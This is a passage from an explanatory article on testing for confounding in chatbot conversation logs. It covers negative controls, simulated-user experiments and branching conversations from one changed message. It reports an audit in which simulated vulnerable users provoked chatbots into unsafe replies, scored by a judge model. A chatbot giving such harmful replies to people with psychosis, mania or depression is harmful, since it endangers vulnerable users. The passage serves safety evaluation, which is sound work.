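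For warm replies, one control outcome is an emergency visit in the month before the conversation, taken from linked medical records. Suppose 30% of acutely distressed users and 10% of mildly distressed ones had such a visit. In the invented log's distress conversations, 22.9% of users who got a warm reply had a visit, compared with 13.3% of the others. A reply can't cause an earlier visit, so this gap of 9.5 points, more than five standard errors, shows that adjusting for topic did not remove all the confounding.

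As a control exposure, the developer could rerun the model on the stored prompt to produce a second reply that the user never sees. This reply can't affect anyone, but it will tend to be warm for the same kinds of prompts as the reply the user saw.

This control can distinguish the harmless chatbot from the harmful one, even though their logs are identical, because rerunning the model adds information that the logs did not contain. Distressed users of the harmful chatbot are all alike, so the warmth of an unseen reply is unrelated to their risk, and the crisis rate is 10% whether the unseen reply is warm or not. With the harmless chatbot, acutely distressed users get more warm replies, both seen and unseen. The crisis rate is therefore 12.3% when the unseen reply is warm and 4.7% when it is not, the same rates as for the replies that users saw.

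Passing such a test doesn't prove that the main estimate is unconfounded. The control may be too weakly related to the hidden confounder. If 52% of acutely distressed users and 50% of mildly distressed ones write from a phone, the expected gap in phone use is 1 point, with a standard error of 2.4, so the test would usually miss the confounding. The control may also reflect some confounders but not others. For example, earlier emergency visits might reflect a long illness but not yesterday's bereavement. A test that uses an unseen reply also can't detect whether users report more crises after warm replies, because a reply they never saw can't influence what they report.

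A failed test shows that the analysis is biased, but without further assumptions it doesn't show how large the bias is in the main estimate.

### A demonstration on simulated users

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, used negative controls to examine experiments in which language models play the users. They told a model to act as a person of a given age and sex, then had this simulated user talk to an assistant that spoke well or badly of a book. Afterwards they asked how likely the user was to read the book. They also asked separate copies of the user about race, citizenship and politics, which a conversation about a book should not change.

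The answers to these control questions often differed between the two versions of the assistant, apparently because the model simulated a different person to fit each conversation. The same thing happened in a simulated opinion survey and with films. The researchers were therefore partly comparing different people, even though they gave both versions to the same simulated person.

They then added more details to each person's description to hold the person fixed. Generic facts such as income and education increased the differences for some models in the survey, while questions closely related to the topic generally reduced them. Adjusting for more covariates can therefore increase bias, at least for a while.

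The study also shows both ways a control can fail. In the book experiment, some demographic controls barely differed between the two versions, even though the estimated effect kept changing as the researchers added details. Those controls were probably too weak to detect the problem. Another control, whether the user had already heard of the book, was more closely related to the outcome, but the conversation itself could influence the user's answer, so it was not a clean control.

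These users are simulated, and the bias arises differently from confounding in a chat log. A real person's traits exist before the conversation and influence which replies they get, whereas in the simulation the conversation changes the traits. The study therefore shows how negative controls behave but does not estimate the confounding in real logs. It also gives a reason not to replace the experiment with simulated users.

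### Rerunning a conversation from one changed message

A developer can also copy a conversation up to some point, change one message, and let both versions continue. Everything before the change is identical, so no earlier trait or event can explain a later difference between them. Random variation could still cause one, but repeated runs average it out.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) audited nine chatbots in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. A language model played users with vulnerabilities such as psychosis, mania or depression and tried to provoke unsafe replies. Another model scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). In about 500 conversations, the researchers found the first reply that scored at least 7 and branched the conversation there.

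In one test, researchers took replies selected for unusually high scores and rewrote the user's message just before each one to make it calmer. They then generated new replies to both the calmer and the original messages. They needed new replies to the original messages because replies selected for high scores tend to score lower on another attempt, even if nothing has changed. The replies to the calmer messages were clearly less concerning.

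In the other test, they replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one. Over the next five turns, its replies were less concerning by an average of 0.41 points on a ten-point scale, with no clear sign that the effect faded. The change is small, but it shows that one reply can influence the chatbot's later behaviour. Someone analysing a log could not easily separate that influence from the effect of the user's own state.

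In the second test, the simulated user also writes new messages after the safer reply, and the model playing the user may drift towards playing a calmer person, as it did in the study by Lin and colleagues. Part of the 0.41 points could come from that drift. The first test avoids this problem because the researchers generated only the chatbot's next reply after the change.

The scores also depend on a language model's judgement. Its ratings correlated modestly with those of individual clinicians (0.49), although two clinicians rating the same reply agreed even less (0.41). Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the chatbots through developer interfaces, without the extra instructions, safety filters and memory that consumer products may have.

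The same method would work on real stored conversations, but only for one step. The developer could change an earlier reply, keep the user's messages as they were, and see what the chatbot writes next. To continue, the developer would need the real user's reaction to words that the user never read. Even a perfect simulation of the chatbot could not show whether its next reply makes a crisis more likely, because no real person takes part in the rerun conversation.
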